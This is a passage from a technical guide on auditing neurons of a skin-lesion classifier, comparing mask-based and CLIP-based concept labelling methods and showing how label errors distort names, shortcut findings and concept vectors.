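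The choice of range also affects whether the pigment network neuron gets the wrong name. In the worked example, its region is half as large as the moles, or about 10% of all pixels if moles cover 20%. With only the top 0.5% of activations, the overlap with "mole" could not reach the cut-off, and the neuron would probably remain unnamed.

The auditor could use the top 0.5% for rulers, ink marks and other small objects, and the highest K-Means range for moles and the larger signs within them. The lower ranges are useful for checking whether a neuron also responds weakly to something else, but the auditor should not use them to name it.

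A fixed cut-off is then less useful than a comparison with chance. The auditor can pair each activation map with the masks of another, randomly chosen photograph, search for the best label again and repeat this 100 times. A neuron keeps its name only if its real IoU is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones. This also helps rule out neurons that respond only to the centre of the picture, where the mole usually is in dermoscopy. Such a neuron would match the moles in other photographs almost as well as those in the right ones, so it would not pass.

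### Label length

Allowing longer labels can't lower the best IoU, because the search still considers the shorter ones. In their study of the guaranteed search, La Rosa and Gilpin point out that with unlimited length the best possible IoU would approach 1. The label would then list everything in the neuron's region without identifying what the neuron detects.

Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU whenever the ratio of its new pixels inside the neuron's region to those outside is higher than the current IoU. If the current IoU is 0.05, having one in 20 of the added pixels inside the region is enough. A region that covers 10% of all pixels contains about one in ten pixels of any unrelated concept, so almost any addition would improve the score. This is one way meaningless compound labels can arise.

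AND has a different weakness, because it depends on two masks. If each mask misses 40% of its concept and the errors are independent, the combined masks capture only 36% of the true overlap. Compound labels with AND are therefore unreliable for fine signs.

La Rosa and Gilpin allow up to three concepts, following earlier work. For an audit, it is more practical to start with one and add a second or third only if it raises the IoU substantially, say by a quarter, including on photographs that the search did not use. In the earlier example, "ruler OR hair" would qualify because it raised the IoU from 0.29 to 0.4, but "AND NOT ink mark" would not because it added only 0.03. A label such as "ruler OR hair" is also useful because it suggests that the neuron may respond to any thin dark line.

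### When to leave a neuron unnamed

An auditor should leave a neuron unnamed if its best IoU is no higher than chance, or if the same label is the best match for a large share of all neurons and the images don't support that label. A default label like "building", which La Rosa and Gilpin found in the lowest activation range, would fail the second check.

The auditor should also withhold a name, however high its IoU, if it depends on masks that failed the earlier check against expert labels.

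When two IoUs are close, the auditor can recalculate each using the share of pixels that the segmenter missed in the checked sample. In the example, the observed IoUs are 0.304 for "mole" and 0.265 for "pigment network". If the sample shows that the segmenter misses about 40% of the network, the corrected value for "pigment network" is 0.375 and the order reverses. Because the correction assumes that errors are spread evenly, the auditor should record "mole or pigment network", rather than switch the name, until a dermatologist has looked at the images.

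Reviewing the undecided neurons takes far less expert time than drawing masks. If 60 of the 512 neurons are undecided and a dermatologist needs two minutes to look at the strongest activations of each, the review takes two hours.

A neuron without a name can still influence the diagnosis, so the auditor should include unnamed neurons when switching neurons off. If the melanoma score depends heavily on an unnamed neuron, the auditor should show that neuron's images to a dermatologist first.

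## Naming neurons without masks

Segmenters often can't outline the fine signs in the invented vocabulary, so overlap with their masks is a poor way to find neurons that respond to those signs. An image–text model doesn't need outlines because it scores how well each phrase fits a whole photograph. The auditor then labels each neuron with the phrase that best fits the photographs it responds to most strongly.

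### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a name

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced a procedure that several medical studies have since adapted. The procedure uses CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training on captioned pictures moved each picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The user supplies a classifier, a set of unlabelled images and a list of phrases.

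The software starts by computing the concept–activation matrix P. If I_i is the vector for photograph *i* and T_j is the vector for phrase *j*, then

P_ij = I_i · T_j

For the invented audit, the matrix has 2,000 rows and 41 columns. It covers 82,000 pairs, but the encoders run only 2,041 times because each score is the product of two stored vectors.

The software then averages each of the neuron's activation maps into one number. For neuron 212, this gives a response vector of 2,000 numbers, one per photograph. A similarity function compares this vector with each column of the matrix, and the phrase whose column matches best becomes the neuron's name.

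The choice of similarity function has a large effect. In one test, cosine similarity gave the correct name to 15.9% of neurons, and the function that Oikarinen and Weng recommend gave it to 95%. They suspect that cosine similarity puts too much weight on images that barely activate the neuron. Their preferred function, SoftWPMI (soft weighted pointwise mutual information), uses only the 100 images with the highest activations. It converts each image's scores into probabilities p(t|x) that add up to 1 over all phrases, and then computes

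score(k, t) = Σ log(1 + w_k(x)·(p(t|x) − 1)) − log p(t)

The weight w_k(x) falls from 0.998 for the image with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth. The term p(t) measures how well, on average, the phrase fits the top images of all neurons in the layer. Subtracting its logarithm penalises phrases that suit almost any neuron.

Suppose only three photographs counted for neuron 212, each with a weight of 1. The first part of the score is the logarithm of the product of the three probabilities. For "mole", the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and their product is 0.1. For "ruler", they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, and their product is 0.08. But every photograph shows a mole, so the layer's average product is 0.05 for "mole" and 0.004 for "ruler". The final scores are log(0.1 / 0.05), or 0.7, for "mole" and log(0.08 / 0.004), or 3.0, for "ruler".

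Using a fixed number of images per neuron is a problem for rare signs. If a sign appears in 20 of the 2,000 photographs, even a perfect detector of that sign will have 80 photographs without it among its top 100, and each of those lowers the score of the correct name. The auditor can use fewer images per neuron or add photographs that show the sign.

### Accuracy on everyday images

Oikarinen and Weng tested their method on the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class, so its correct name is known. Accuracy was 95% with the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary and probing images from the same collection as the training images. It fell to 46.2% with small images from another collection.

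Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection on a scene classifier, using the same images and vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the final-layer neurons correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although only Network Dissection had access to the human masks. Audits mostly concern hidden neurons, which have no official names. For 500 randomly chosen hidden neurons, they report that the description was a good match 65.5% of the time.

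CLIP-Dissect can name a concept that the probing images don't contain. When the probing set had no pictures of dogs, it still labelled 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons with the correct breed. This could help with a sign that is missing from the invented photographs, but the auditor would have no image to check the name against.

The accuracy of the names also depends on the type of network. *LINE* tested names by generating pictures of each named concept and measuring how well a neuron's activation separated them from other pictures. CLIP-Dissect's names had an area under the ROC curve of 0.87 to 0.90 on four convolutional networks, but only 0.74 and 0.76 on two vision transformers, a newer type of network. LINE's own names averaged 0.95 overall. To find them, it used a language model to propose new names and an image generator to draw them, then kept the name whose pictures activated the neuron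 most. On average, 25% of the concepts it found were missing from the starting vocabulary. A medical version would need a generator that can draw streaks or a blue-white veil accurately.

### What is lost without location

Averaging a neuron's activation map discards the location of its response. In a 7 by 7 map, a neuron with a value of 10 in two cells along a ruler and 0 elsewhere has the same average, 0.41, as a neuron with a value of 0.41 in every cell. CLIP-Dissect can't distinguish these two responses, even though only the first is evidence of a small object.

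The image–text scores also apply to the whole photograph, so a neuron that responds to rulers can be named "blue-white veil" if the photographs that activate it most show both. Oikarinen and Weng call the missing spatial information their method's main limitation.

In *SAND*, Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) addressed this by hiding the parts of an image where the neuron is inactive before CLIP scores it. For neuron 212, this would leave the strip with the ruler and little of the mole. They also had an image generator make pictures from the names given to neurons in a network's last block. Of the pictures made from SAND's names, 38% ranked in the top 0.1% of inputs by the neuron's activation, compared with 23% for CLIP-Dissect's names.

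Hiding the background has drawbacks for medical signs. Streaks are defined partly by their position at the edge of a mole, so CLIP may not recognise them if the rest of the mole is hidden. A coarse activation map also leaves some neighbouring tissue visible. The names are moderately stable. When Srinivas and colleagues changed the threshold that determines which parts to hide, 76% to 88% of the names stayed exactly the same, and many of the others changed to similar ones.

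They also applied SAND to a chest X-ray classifier. Two of the neurons that most strongly drove its output for an enlarged heart received the sensible name "Enlarged heart silhouette". But a neuron that strongly drove the output for a collapsed lung received the name "Visualization of abdominal contents in chest". Either the name is wrong or the classifier relies on something unrelated to the disease, and an auditor can't tell which from the name alone.

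Sannomiya and Hotta (2025), in *Accuracy Improvement of Neuron Concept Discovery Using CLIP with Grad-CAM-Based Attention Regions*, instead crop each image to the area that Grad-CAM highlights. They report that this gives more accurate names than cropping from the centre. But a Grad-CAM heatmap combines many neurons, so the cropped area may include things that the neuron being examined doesn't respond to.

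### Chest X-rays and nouns from reports

MAMMI is an early medical adaptation from 2024. Kim and colleagues used it to name the neurons of a chest X-ray classifier trained on 14 disease classes, with a vocabulary of nouns that software extracted from radiology reports. MAMMI varies the number of images per neuron because some diseases are much rarer than others. It can also give a neuron several nouns, as it did for 361 of the 1,024 neurons in the second-to-last layer.

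Kim and colleagues also tried two vocabularies with no medical focus and found that methods made for everyday images gave unsatisfactory results when applied directly to X-rays. They blame the uneven frequency of the diseases and the lack of clinical terms, since a method cannot choose "atelectasis" (a collapsed lung) from a list that doesn't include it.

The comparison with TSI, the mask-based method of Khakzar and colleagues, is more informative. Kim and colleagues report that MAMMI performed better, even though TSI's list was shorter and contained the correct names, which should have made its task easier. MAMMI also did better when both methods used the same list. But a method can outperform TSI and still give many wrong names, so MAMMI's names for hidden neurons need checking.

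The conference that accepted the paper also published its peer reviews. Two of the three reviewers recommended rejection and the third a weak acceptance, and none changed their score after Kim and colleagues replied. The reviewers objected that Kim and colleagues had tested one classifier on one dataset, and that no clinician had validated the nouns. One reviewer pointed out that many medical terms have more than one word. For example, a list of single nouns can't exactly match "pleural thickening", one of the 14 classes.

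Kim and colleagues tuned the setting that controls how many images MAMMI uses by checking how closely the resulting names matched the expected ones. A reviewer objected that this assumes the classifier works as people expect. If a neuron meant to detect pneumonia responds to a text marker instead, "pneumonia" is the wrong name for it, but tuning would favour settings that produce that name. An auditor who uses MAMMI to look for unexpected behaviour should therefore fix the setting beforehand or tune it on another network.

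### Implants, calcifications and density in mammograms

Salahuddin and colleagues adapted CLIP-Dissect to mammograms by replacing CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, an image–text model trained on mammograms and reports. Their vocabulary is the list of 763 clinical and everyday terms described earlier.

Neuron 451 appears to respond to breast implants. In the balanced probing set of 84 mammograms, four of its top five images showed an implant, and four of its top five terms mentioned one. This evidence is weaker than it seems because half the images show implants, so a neuron unrelated to implants would still have at least four implant images in its top five about 18% of the time. The layer also has hundreds of neurons to pick an example from. Comparing the neuron's activations over all 84 images would be a better test.

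For this probing set, Salahuddin and colleagues set the number of top images to 84, so every image counted towards a neuron's name, including those without implants. If they kept Oikarinen and Weng's weights, which range only from 0.998 to 0.97, the neuron's activations had much less influence on its name than usual.

All top five terms for neuron 242 contained "calcification", and all of its top five images showed several calcifications. With help from a radiologist, Salahuddin and colleagues confirmed three of the terms in those images: benign skin calcification, cluster calcification and benign calcification. Secretory calcification didn't appear in the images, and "stable calcification" is one of the vocabulary's terms that don't apply to a single mammogram. The researchers suspect that the model matches the keyword and gives little weight to the words around it. If so, an auditor could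 report that the neuron responds to calcifications, but not that it responds to benign ones.

This distinction affects the results on fine-tuning, which is further training for a specific task. A network fine-tuned to detect suspicious calcifications matched seven terms for the form of calcifications, compared with four for the original network. But several of the new terms, such as "eggshell calcification", describe benign findings, and the network no longer matched "amorphous calcification", which can indicate cancer. The network may have become more sensitive to benign calcifications, or the names may have shifted among phrases that share a keyword.

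Fine-tuning for breast density instead slightly reduced the number of density terms matched in the network's middle and last layers, although the fine-tuned network classified density with an accuracy of 0.86. It may represent density through many neurons together, none of which matches a phrase well. Because the vocabulary contains near-duplicates, a network can also lose a term without losing the concept. The number of matched terms is therefore a poor measure of what a network can recognise.

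The network trained on mammograms also failed to match six terms containing "architectural" or "distortion". Architectural distortion, in which breast tissue pulls towards a point, can be a subtle sign of cancer. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the network didn't learn it because it is subtle and rare in the training data. But if Mammo-CLIP couldn't recognise distortion, even a neuron that detected it well wouldn't receive that name.

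Norwegian researchers have since reproduced the main results and applied the method to their own classifier, a network trained only on images. Its neurons matched the vocabulary less closely than Mammo-CLIP's did, and more of them received names unrelated to mammography. The researchers attribute this to training without text, and suggest that such classifiers may be harder to explain to clinicians.

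### Checking names against radiology reports

Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCONCEPT*, named features in abdominal CT scans and then checked the names against radiology reports. They examined Merlin, an image–text model for CT, and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as many features, few of them active at once. If **f** is Merlin's vector for a scan, the autoencoder computes

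**z** = ReLU(W_e **f** + b_e), and **f̂** = W_d **z** + b_d

Each number in **z** is the activation of one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The autoencoder learns to make **f̂** resemble **f** while keeping the sum of the activations small. This should make each feature more specific and easier to name than an ordinary neuron.

Each feature's column in the matrix W_d is the direction in which the feature changes Merlin's vector. Haque and colleagues compared that column with Merlin's text vectors for a list of medical terms and chose the closest term as the feature's name. They drew the list from the UMLS and added synonyms from ChatGPT. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, this naming step doesn't use a feature's top images.

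For each scan, MedGemma, a medical language model, received the names of the most active features and the radiology report, and classified each name as aligned, unaligned or uncertain. In the first dataset, the median share of aligned names was about 30 to 35%, or roughly 8 of the top 25. In the second, it was under 10%, or at most two of the 25, and more than 80% of the names were unaligned.

A name can be unaligned because the report contradicts it or because the report doesn't mention it. Radiologists often leave out normal organs and minor findings, so many correct names may have no support in the report. Suppose the report supports 8 of 25 names, 2 are uncertain and 15 are unaligned. If a radiologist confirmed 10 of those 15 on the scan, 18 of the 25 names would count as correct instead of 8. Haque and colleagues suggest that the large difference between the two datasets may come partly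 from how detailed their reports are.

When a report doesn't mention what a name describes, the name may be wrong or the report may be incomplete. Haque and colleagues found that the unaligned names often included rare findings or details of procedures, which they regard as possible overprediction. A radiologist would have to check a sample of scans to tell wrong names from omissions in the reports.

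The share of aligned names needs a baseline too, because some names, such as "liver", would agree with the report for almost any abdominal scan. An auditor could compare each scan's names with another patient's report and see how far the aligned share falls. *MEDCONCEPT* doesn't include this comparison. It does show that the results hardly change when MedGemma's answers are allowed to vary more, but MedGemma could still be consistently wrong.

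### Comparing similar skin images

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses both images that activate a neuron and images that don't. For each top image, it finds the most similar image with below-average activation. For neuron 212, this might be a photograph of a similar mole without a ruler.

They then subtract what the two images have in common. If φ⁺ is the vector for the top image and φ⁻ the vector for its counterpart, both of length 1, the adjusted vector is

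v = φ⁺ − γ(φ⁺ · φ⁻)φ⁻

where γ sets the strength of the subtraction, from 0 for none to 1 for full. They combine these vectors over the neuron's top images, weighted by activation, and choose the phrase closest to the result. Apart from the subtraction, the procedure resembles SemanticLens, an earlier method that averages the vectors of a neuron's top images.

Their medical test covered 64 sparse-autoencoder features of WhyLesion-CLIP, an image–text model for skin lesions, and used about 25,000 dermoscopy images. The basic vocabulary contained only the dataset's eight diagnoses. For two other versions, a general vision-language model added phrases after seeing either the top images alone or both kinds of image. A different dermatology model, DermLIP, then scored how well each chosen name fitted new images. The table gives the correlation between those scores and the features' activations,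 in per cent.

| Naming method | Diagnoses only | Phrases from top images added | Phrases from both kinds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Linear Explanations (fits activations to phrase scores) | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, full strength | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, half strength | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

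The half-strength version has the highest score, 25.3%, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is about as large as the standard error of either score, so the results from 64 features don't establish that one method is better. Even the best correlation, 0.25, is weak, with DermLIP's scores accounting for about 6% of the variation in a feature's activation. The contrasting images seem to help more reliably when the language model proposes phrases, since every method scored highest in the last column.

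Full subtraction did badly because the two kinds of skin images were so similar, with an average similarity of 0.96. At that similarity, half-strength subtraction leaves a vector of length 0.56, while full subtraction leaves one of only 0.28, with little to distinguish one phrase from another. An auditor of the invented classifier should expect the same problem, since most dermoscopy photographs show a brown spot in the middle of skin.

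In some cases the comparison produced a more specific name. Several methods named one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the images were taken. The contrasting images had been taken the same way, and Contrastive Semantic Projection chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. For another feature, the name changed from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs". The developers chose both examples, and the published scores don't measure how often such improvements occur.

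### When the labelling model resembles the audited one

Three of these medical studies each used a single model both to compute the features and to name them. Salahuddin and colleagues used Mammo-CLIP to name neurons in its own image encoder. Haque and colleagues took both the features and the text vectors from Merlin, and Bouanani and colleagues took both from WhyLesion-CLIP.

Naming a neuron with scores from its own encoder makes the name look more reliable than it is. A neuron near the end of an image encoder helps determine the image's vector, and the naming method compares the neuron with scores computed from that vector, so some agreement is almost inevitable. The encoder's errors also affect both the neuron and the scores. If the encoder can't tell a scar from a tumour, its neurons will respond to both, and its scores for "tumour" will be high for both. The neuron will then get the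 name "tumour" with a good score.

Sharing only training data can have a similar effect. Suppose an image–text model and a classifier both learned from X-rays in which most patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) had a chest drain. The image–text model may give drains a high score for "pneumothorax", because that word appears in the reports. If the classifier has a neuron that responds to drains, the audit may name it "pneumothorax" and present a shortcut as a sign of the disease.

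The problem also affects comparisons between networks. Salahuddin and colleagues conclude that training on mammograms gives a network more mammography concepts than training on everyday pictures. But they used a different labelling model for each network. For the network trained on everyday pictures, the labelling model combined an image encoder trained on everyday pictures with a text encoder trained on medical text, and they describe no training that aligned the two, so its scores may mean very little.

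An additional experiment used ordinary CLIP to name neurons in both networks, with everyday pictures as the probing images. The network trained on everyday pictures then matched more terms of both kinds, including mammography terms, so the ranking of the networks changed with the labelling model and the images. The most useful comparison would use the mammography-trained Mammo-CLIP and the same mammograms for both networks, but none of the setups did this.

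Shared weights could also explain part of the Norwegian result. Mammo-CLIP's neurons may have matched the vocabulary better than the in-house classifier's because Mammo-CLIP was used to label its own neurons, regardless of any benefit from training with text.

MAMMI avoids shared weights because its image–text model and the audited classifier are separate networks. For the invented audit, the auditor should choose a labelling model trained on other hospitals' images, if one exists, and keep it fixed when comparing classifiers. Running a second labelling model is also worthwhile, because if both return "streaks", the name is more credible, provided the two models weren't trained on the same public images. Bouanani and colleagues took a step in this direction by using DermLIP as a separate judge, though a judge can only lower the score of a bad name and can't replace the name.

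### Masks or image–text scores

Masks, including the automated ones that La Rosa and Gilpin use, show whether a neuron responds to the part of an image where a concept appears, while image–text scores show only whether it responds to images that contain the concept. Masks are therefore better for concepts that appear in every image. Every photograph in the invented set shows a mole and the surrounding skin, so an image–text score can't distinguish a mole neuron from a skin neuron.

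Image–text scores have an advantage where a concept has no clear outline. Breast density is the proportion of dense tissue in the whole breast, and a neuron may encode it through a slight response over a large area. A mask of the dense tissue would show where that tissue lies, but not whether the breast counts as dense. Averaging the activation map loses little information here, because the overall response encodes the density.

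An auditor may not need a labelling model for breast density, because radiologists already grade it in datasets such as VinDr-Mammo. The auditor can check whether a neuron's average activation rises with the grade. The same approach works for any sign that doctors routinely record for the whole image.

The table applies these considerations to the types of concept in the vocabulary and to diffuse signs. No medical study has compared the two approaches for each type, so the recommendations are partly inferred from how the methods work.

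| Type of concept | Masks | Image–text scores | Recommended start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | good for large structures | poor if every image shows the structure | masks |
| Lesion | good if the outline is clear | useful if only some images show it | masks, then image–text scores for faint lesions |
| Fine sign | often cover the whole mole | may detect the sign, but confuse it with others in the same images | image–text scores, then a dermatologist |
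| Descriptive attribute | no clear set of pixels | may respond to the noun and miss the adjective | image–text scores with opposite phrases |
| Artefact | show where the object is | may confuse it with the disease it accompanies | masks |
| Diffuse sign, such as breast density | little use | suitable in principle | existing grades, otherwise image–text scores |

"Opposite phrases" means testing "irregular border" against "smooth border", as with the segmenter. If the two phrases score equally well on a neuron's top images, the auditor should drop the adjective.

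Running both methods takes little time. CLIP-Dissect named the neurons in five layers of a standard network in under four minutes, and Salahuddin and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours for their experiments. The auditor can then use disagreements between the methods to decide what a dermatologist should look at first. If the masks give "mole" for a neuron and the image–text scores give "pigment network", the segmenter may have missed the faint lines, or the image–text model may have picked up a sign that merely occurs in the same photographs. The dermatologist can compare the neuron's activation maps with the photographs to see whether the high values follow the pigment network or cover the whole mole.

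## Measuring label errors and what they do to the findings

When the masks and the image–text scores disagree about a neuron, the auditor knows which images to show the dermatologist. But both methods can make the same mistake, so to find out how often the automated labels are wrong, the auditor has to compare a sample of them with expert labels for each concept.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the labelling model's errors for a concept. Sensitivity is the share of photographs marked by the model among those that show the sign. Specificity is the share left unmarked among those that do not.

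### How many photographs to check

The number of photographs depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a proportion *p* and a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 0.10, the auditor needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62, photographs that really show the sign. If the sign is in 5% of photographs, a random sample needs about 1,240 photographs to include 62 with the sign. Specificity is much easier to measure, because the same sample has nearly 1,200 photographs without the sign, enough for a margin of about 0.02.

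The 100 photographs planned earlier for the two dermatologists would include about five with such a sign. If the segmenter found four of the five, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 0.28 to 0.99, which is too wide to be useful. The 62 photographs should also come from different patients, since the segmenter will probably get ten pictures of one mole all right or all wrong.

### Sampling by automated label

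Checking random photographs wastes the dermatologist's time on moles that obviously lack the sign. The auditor can pick photographs by their automated label instead. Suppose again that 100 of the 2,000 invented photographs show shiny white streaks, and the segmenter now has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. It marks 270 photographs and leaves 1,730 unmarked. The auditor sends the dermatologist half of the marked photographs and a tenth of the unmarked ones.

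| Automated label | Photographs | Checked | Streaks present among those checked | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 270 | 135 | 40 | 2 |
| absent | 1,730 | 173 | 2 | 10 |

Marked photographs make up 44% of the sample but only 13.5% of the probing set, so each checked photograph has to be weighted by the number of photographs it represents. The 40 correct marks stand for 80 photographs and the 2 misses stand for 20, so sensitivity is 80 / 100, or 0.80. Specificity, weighted the same way, is 1,710 / 1,900, or 0.90. Without weighting, the sample would wrongly give a sensitivity of 40 / 42, or 0.95, and a specificity of 171 / 266, or 0.64.

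This design is efficient for estimating what share of the marks are right, because a random sample would need about 1,000 photographs to include 135 marked ones. It is less reliable for estimating sensitivity, because that estimate depends on two missed photographs that count for ten each. The estimate would have been 0.89 if the dermatologist had happened to find one miss, and 0.67 with four.

The segmenter's scores can reduce the number of photographs the auditor has to check. Suppose 230 of the unmarked photographs scored just below the threshold, and 18 of the 20 misses are among them. The auditor could check all 230, plus 110 of the marked photographs and 200 of the other 1,500 unmarked ones. These 540 photographs would give a sensitivity estimate about as precise as one from 1,240 photographs chosen at random. The saving disappears if the segmenter scores faint streaks near zero, because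 the misses are then scattered among the 1,500.

A photograph chosen for one sign can be used for the others too, as long as the auditor records its overall chance of selection and weights it by the inverse of that chance.

### What the experts should see

The dermatologists should label the photographs without seeing the automated labels, the melanoma scores or the biopsy results. An expert who sees a proposed label tends to accept it, as may have happened in the SkinCon check. Knowing the diagnosis is just as harmful, because someone who has read "melanoma" will look harder for streaks. The auditor should also shuffle the marked and unmarked photographs and not reveal how many of each there are.

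The two dermatologists should work independently and be allowed to answer "can't tell". A third can settle disagreements, but the report should include the original answers. The rule for combining answers affects the result. In *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers judged 200 questions about medical images against three quality criteria. 96% of the questions met all the criteria by majority vote, but only 90.5% did when all three reviewers had to agree that the criteria were met.

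For each concept, the audit should report the weighted sensitivity and specificity, their intervals, and how many photographs with and without the sign they were calculated from. It should also report these figures separately for photographs the classifier classified as malignant and those it classified as harmless, for reasons explained in the ruler question below.

### When most positive labels are wrong

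When a sign is rare, most of a segmenter's marks can be false even if its error rates seem acceptable. If 5% of 1,000 photographs show the sign, a segmenter with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 makes 40 correct marks and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of its marks are correct.

The same segmenter's marks are right much more often when the sign is common. If 300 of the 1,000 photographs had the sign, the segmenter would make 240 correct marks and 70 false ones, so 77% of its marks would be right. The share of correct marks measured on one collection of images therefore doesn't carry over to another with a different mix of moles. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, though they also change when the images get harder.

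An auditor who only wants to know how common the sign is can correct for the errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula, a standard tool in epidemiology:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), which is the correct value of 0.05, or 5%. For rare signs, the result is very sensitive to the estimated specificity. An estimate of 0.92 instead of 0.90 would give 7.6%, 0.88 would give 2.2%, and 0.85 would give a result below zero. With a sample of 200 photographs without the sign, the specificity estimate has a margin of error of about 0.04, so the auditor could barely distinguish a sign in 10% of photographs from one that never occurs.

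The formula also doesn't identify which 40 of the 135 marks are right, so it can't correct a neuron's name. The effect on the names depends on which photographs are falsely marked. Suppose one neuron responds to exactly the 50 photographs with shiny white streaks, and another to 95 photographs in which the skin reflects the lamp. For simplicity, the table matches whole photographs rather than pixels.

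| Where the 95 false marks fall | IoU of the streak neuron with "streaks" | IoU of the reflection neuron with "streaks" |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| on the photographs with reflections | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The segmenter has the same sensitivity and specificity in both rows, but in the second, the classifier neuron that best matches the "streaks" label detects reflections. The auditor can use the dermatologist's sample to tell these cases apart, but only by looking at the false marks and recording what they show. If most of them are reflections, "reflection" belongs in the vocabulary.

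### Scores that hide a bad name

Some ways of scoring a neuron's name would not reveal such errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* puts 19 published methods in one mathematical framework with 18 different scores. Many popular scores failed at least one of the paper's two tests, which involve removing or adding labels. Those that failed include recall on its own, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and the difference in mean activation between images with and without the concept.

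Recall here is the share of a neuron's strongly activating images that fit its name. If every image shows a mole, "mole" has a recall of 1 for every neuron, so recall can't show that a name is too broad.

When a sign is rare, AUC can stay high even if many of its labels are missing. For example, a neuron might respond equally to the 100 photographs out of 2,000 that show the sign, and not at all to the rest. With complete labels, its AUC is 1. If the labelling model misses half of the 100, the AUC is still about 0.99, because the 50 wrongly unmarked photographs are a small share of the 1,950 labelled as lacking the sign. The difference in mean activation would also fall by only about 3%, but the IoU would fall from 1 to 0.5. The AUC figures quoted earlier for the names from LINE and CLIP-Dissect may therefore be too high for names that are too narrow.

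The same framework also rules out tests that use only a neuron's top images and some random ones. As with the unweighted sample, the top images are heavily overrepresented and the score doesn't correct for this.

### Two kinds of noise on the ruler question

Label noise means errors in the concept labels. For a shortcut, the auditor needs to know whether the errors are related to what the classifier predicts. Suppose that rulers appear in 30% of the photographs that the invented classifier calls malignant and in 10% of those it calls harmless. A segmenter with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both groups would mark

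Suppose a concept is present in 30% of the images in one group and 10% in another, and an automated labeler marks it in 80% of the images that contain it and 10% of those that don't. The labeler would then mark the concept in 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 31% of the first group and 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 17% of the second.

The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14. In general, noise of this kind multiplies the true gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. The shortcut therefore looks weaker, and the auditor would need about 2.4 times as many photographs to establish the smaller gap equally firmly.

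Now suppose that rulers are in 10% of both groups, so there is no association. But the photographs called malignant often have dark, hairy or ink-marked moles, and the segmenter mistakes some dark lines for ruler markings. Its specificity is 0.80 in that group and 0.90 in the other.

| Situation | Called malignant | Called harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| rulers associated with the output, true shares | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
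| the same, with equal error rates | 31% | 17% | 14 points |
| rulers not associated with the output, true shares | 10% | 10% | none |
| the same, with more false marks in the malignant group | 26% | 17% | 9 points |

The last row shows a false shortcut. With 1,000 photographs in each group, the gap would be almost five times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant on any ordinary test. Adding more photographs would make the auditor more confident in this false finding.

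Label errors that depend on the diagnosis can also hide a real shortcut. If rulers were in 30% of malignant photographs and 10% of benign ones, and the segmenter's specificity were 0.90 for malignant photographs but 0.75 for benign ones, it would mark rulers in 31% of the malignant photographs and 30.5% of the benign ones.

The Rogan–Gladen formula removes the false shortcut if the auditor applies it with each group's own specificity, because the corrected share is then 10% in both groups. Using a single average specificity of 0.85 would instead give corrected shares of 17% and 3%, a wider gap than the one in the uncorrected labels.

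The validation sample therefore has to include enough photographs from both groups. With 100 ruler-free photographs in each, the margin of error for the difference in specificity is about 0.10, which is as large as the difference that caused the false shortcut. With 400 in each, it is about 0.05. Someone without medical training can check that many photographs for rulers in a few hours, but checking them for streaks or a blue-white veil would be a serious expense. Auditors who can't afford it should not report a small gap in such a sign as a finding.

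### What wrong labels do to concept vectors

Auditors also use concept labels to find a direction in a classifier's internal activity that represents a concept. This direction, called a concept activation vector, need not correspond to a single neuron. The simplest way to compute it is to average a layer's activity over the images labelled "present" and subtract the average over those labelled "absent". TCAV, the best-known method of this kind, tests whether moving an image's activity along the vector would raise the score for a diagnosis.

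In the rare-sign example, 30% of the 135 photographs labelled "present" have the sign, as do 1% of the 865 labelled "absent". If the errors are random, the vector still points in the right direction on average, but it is only about 28% as long as it would be with correct labels. The random differences between photographs don't shrink with it, so a vector computed from a small sample may point in almost any direction.

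If all the false marks are reflections, the vector contains 28% of the difference that streaks make and 70% of the difference that reflections make. It then mainly represents reflections, even though it is labeled as streaks, and a larger sample won't change that.

Label errors harm TCAV more when they are linked to the classifier's output. In the false-shortcut example, with groups of equal size, the classifier predicted malignancy for 60% of the photographs marked "ruler" and 47% of those not marked. The "ruler" vector therefore includes part of the difference between malignant and harmless in that layer. Moving along it could raise the melanoma score even if rulers had no effect on the classifier.

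### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then computes its diagnosis from them alone. It trains on concept labels, so it learns the errors in them. An audit uses labels differently, to examine a classifier that already exists, but researchers have used concept bottleneck models to run controlled experiments with wrong labels, though the two main studies used no medical images.

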